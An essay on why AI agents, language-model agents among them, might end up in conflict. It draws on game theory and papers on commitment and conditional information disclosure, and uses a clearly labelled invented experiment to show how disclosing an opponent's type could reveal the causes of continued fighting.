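More capable agents might not need a fight to reveal their types. Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, consider two ways intelligent and rational systems could end up in conflict. Fighting may not leave them worse off by their own standards, which includes cases where they have a strong enough preference for it. Otherwise, they must be capable enough to fight but not capable enough to avoid it, for instance because they cannot prove what they know or bind themselves to an agreement. Software might be able to do both more easily than governments can. For example, one program could inspect another, but a foreign minister cannot show anyone their state of mind.

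An agent may still prefer not to prove its strength. Suppose a strong B has a secret weapon that gives it a 70% chance of winning a prize of 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. On average, a fight would leave B with 60 and A with 20. A thinks B is probably weak and offers too little, so they fight. If B could prove its strength, both would prefer a split of 70 for B and 30 for A to fighting. But if the proof also shows A how to counter the weapon, B's chance of winning falls to 40%. B would then expect 30 from fighting, and A could settle by offering little more than that, so B does better to keep its secret and fight.

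In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that agents reveal private information only if the other agent has committed to a suitable response. In this example, B's program would reveal the weapon only if A's program was bound to give 70 to an opponent that proved it was strong. A would then get 30 instead of 20, and B would get 70 instead of 60. The solution needs both proof and commitment, so a fight between agents that lack either ability could have two causes at once.

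*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that the agents would have to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Even that would not be enough for language models, because a model's code is mostly a vast table of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how the model will behave. If agents fought even though they could prove their types and make binding commitments, private information would be a much less likely explanation. Researchers cannot draw that inference about current models, and to learn what effect disclosure would have, they have to disclose the agents' information themselves.

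### A disclosure at round five

The following experiment is invented. Two hundred fights between language-model agents, A and B, have reached round five without a settlement. B is strong in half of them and weak in the rest, and A does not know which. The researcher picks 100 of the fights at random and truthfully tells A whether B is strong or weak. In the next round, 62 of these fights end in a settlement, compared with 14 of the other 100.

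The gap is 48 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36 to 60. The information was assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the gap is good evidence that disclosure increased settlement. If disclosure never discouraged anyone from settling, 14 of the 62 would have settled anyway and the other 48 settled because of it.

This does not show that ignorance of B's type started those 48 fights. They could have begun for another reason, and the sample excludes fights that ended before round five. To test whether ignorance starts fights, the researcher would have to disclose B's type before the first round. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses a similar design for bargaining over a single item. Both agents, one of them or neither receives full information about the other, and their instructions are otherwise the same.

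The result also does not show that A would have learned B's type from the fighting. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and found that using correct information about an opponent is a different ability from inferring it. An agent that settles as soon as someone tells it its opponent's type might otherwise have fought for another fifty rounds without working it out.

The interruption itself could have had an effect, since an agent may take any message as a hint to end the fight. To test this, the researcher could send a third group a message of the same length that repeats something A already knows. If 40 of 100 fights then settled, the information would account for only 22 of the 48 points. The researcher could also check the terms of the settlements, since A should concede more to a strong B than to a weak one. If A and B split the prize evenly regardless of the message's content,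 B's type probably mattered little. Liang and Xu found that the divisions were closer to equal than the benchmark for all nine of their models, so an even split may be the default for such agents.

The effect may also differ between types. Suppose A and B settled 44 of the 50 fights in which A learned that B was strong, but only 18 of the 50 in which A learned that B was weak. On learning that B is weak, A has a reason to demand more. If B does not know that A has found out, it will keep posing as strong and refuse. Many of the 38 fights that continued would then still be due to private information, because B would not know that its bluff had failed.

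Others among the 38 may need more time. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a fight over private information has an 85% chance of ending soon after the type comes out, and that any other fight has the same 14% chance as the undisclosed group. For 62 of the 100 fights to settle, about 68 must have been over private information. Ten of those 68 would still be going after the next round, along with 28 fights with some other cause.

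To find out what the rest are doing, the researcher can return each of the 38 to its saved state at round five, repeat the disclosure and change one more thing.

| Possible reason for continuing | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| B does not know that A is informed | Tell both agents | They settle |
| A does not use the information | Tell A what fighting on is now worth to it | A settles |
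| Neither trusts an agreement | Make any agreement binding | They settle |
| The instructions or the role forbid giving in | Remove them | They settle |
| A wants the fight | Offer A more than it could win by fighting, with the terms guaranteed | A refuses |

Some of the 38 should also be rerun with the disclosure alone, because they continued partly by chance. On the assumptions above, about 12 would settle if all 38 were rerun this way. So if 30 settle when agreements are binding, that is evidence of a commitment problem, but 14 settling would hardly be.

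A refusal of generous, guaranteed terms still wouldn't show where A's preference for fighting came from. The researcher could repeat the offer with different wording, with another character for A to play, and with no character at all. If A accepts once the warlike role is gone, the role explains the fight. If A has shown that it understands the offer and can accept it, but keeps refusing every version, a disposition left by training becomes the better explanation.
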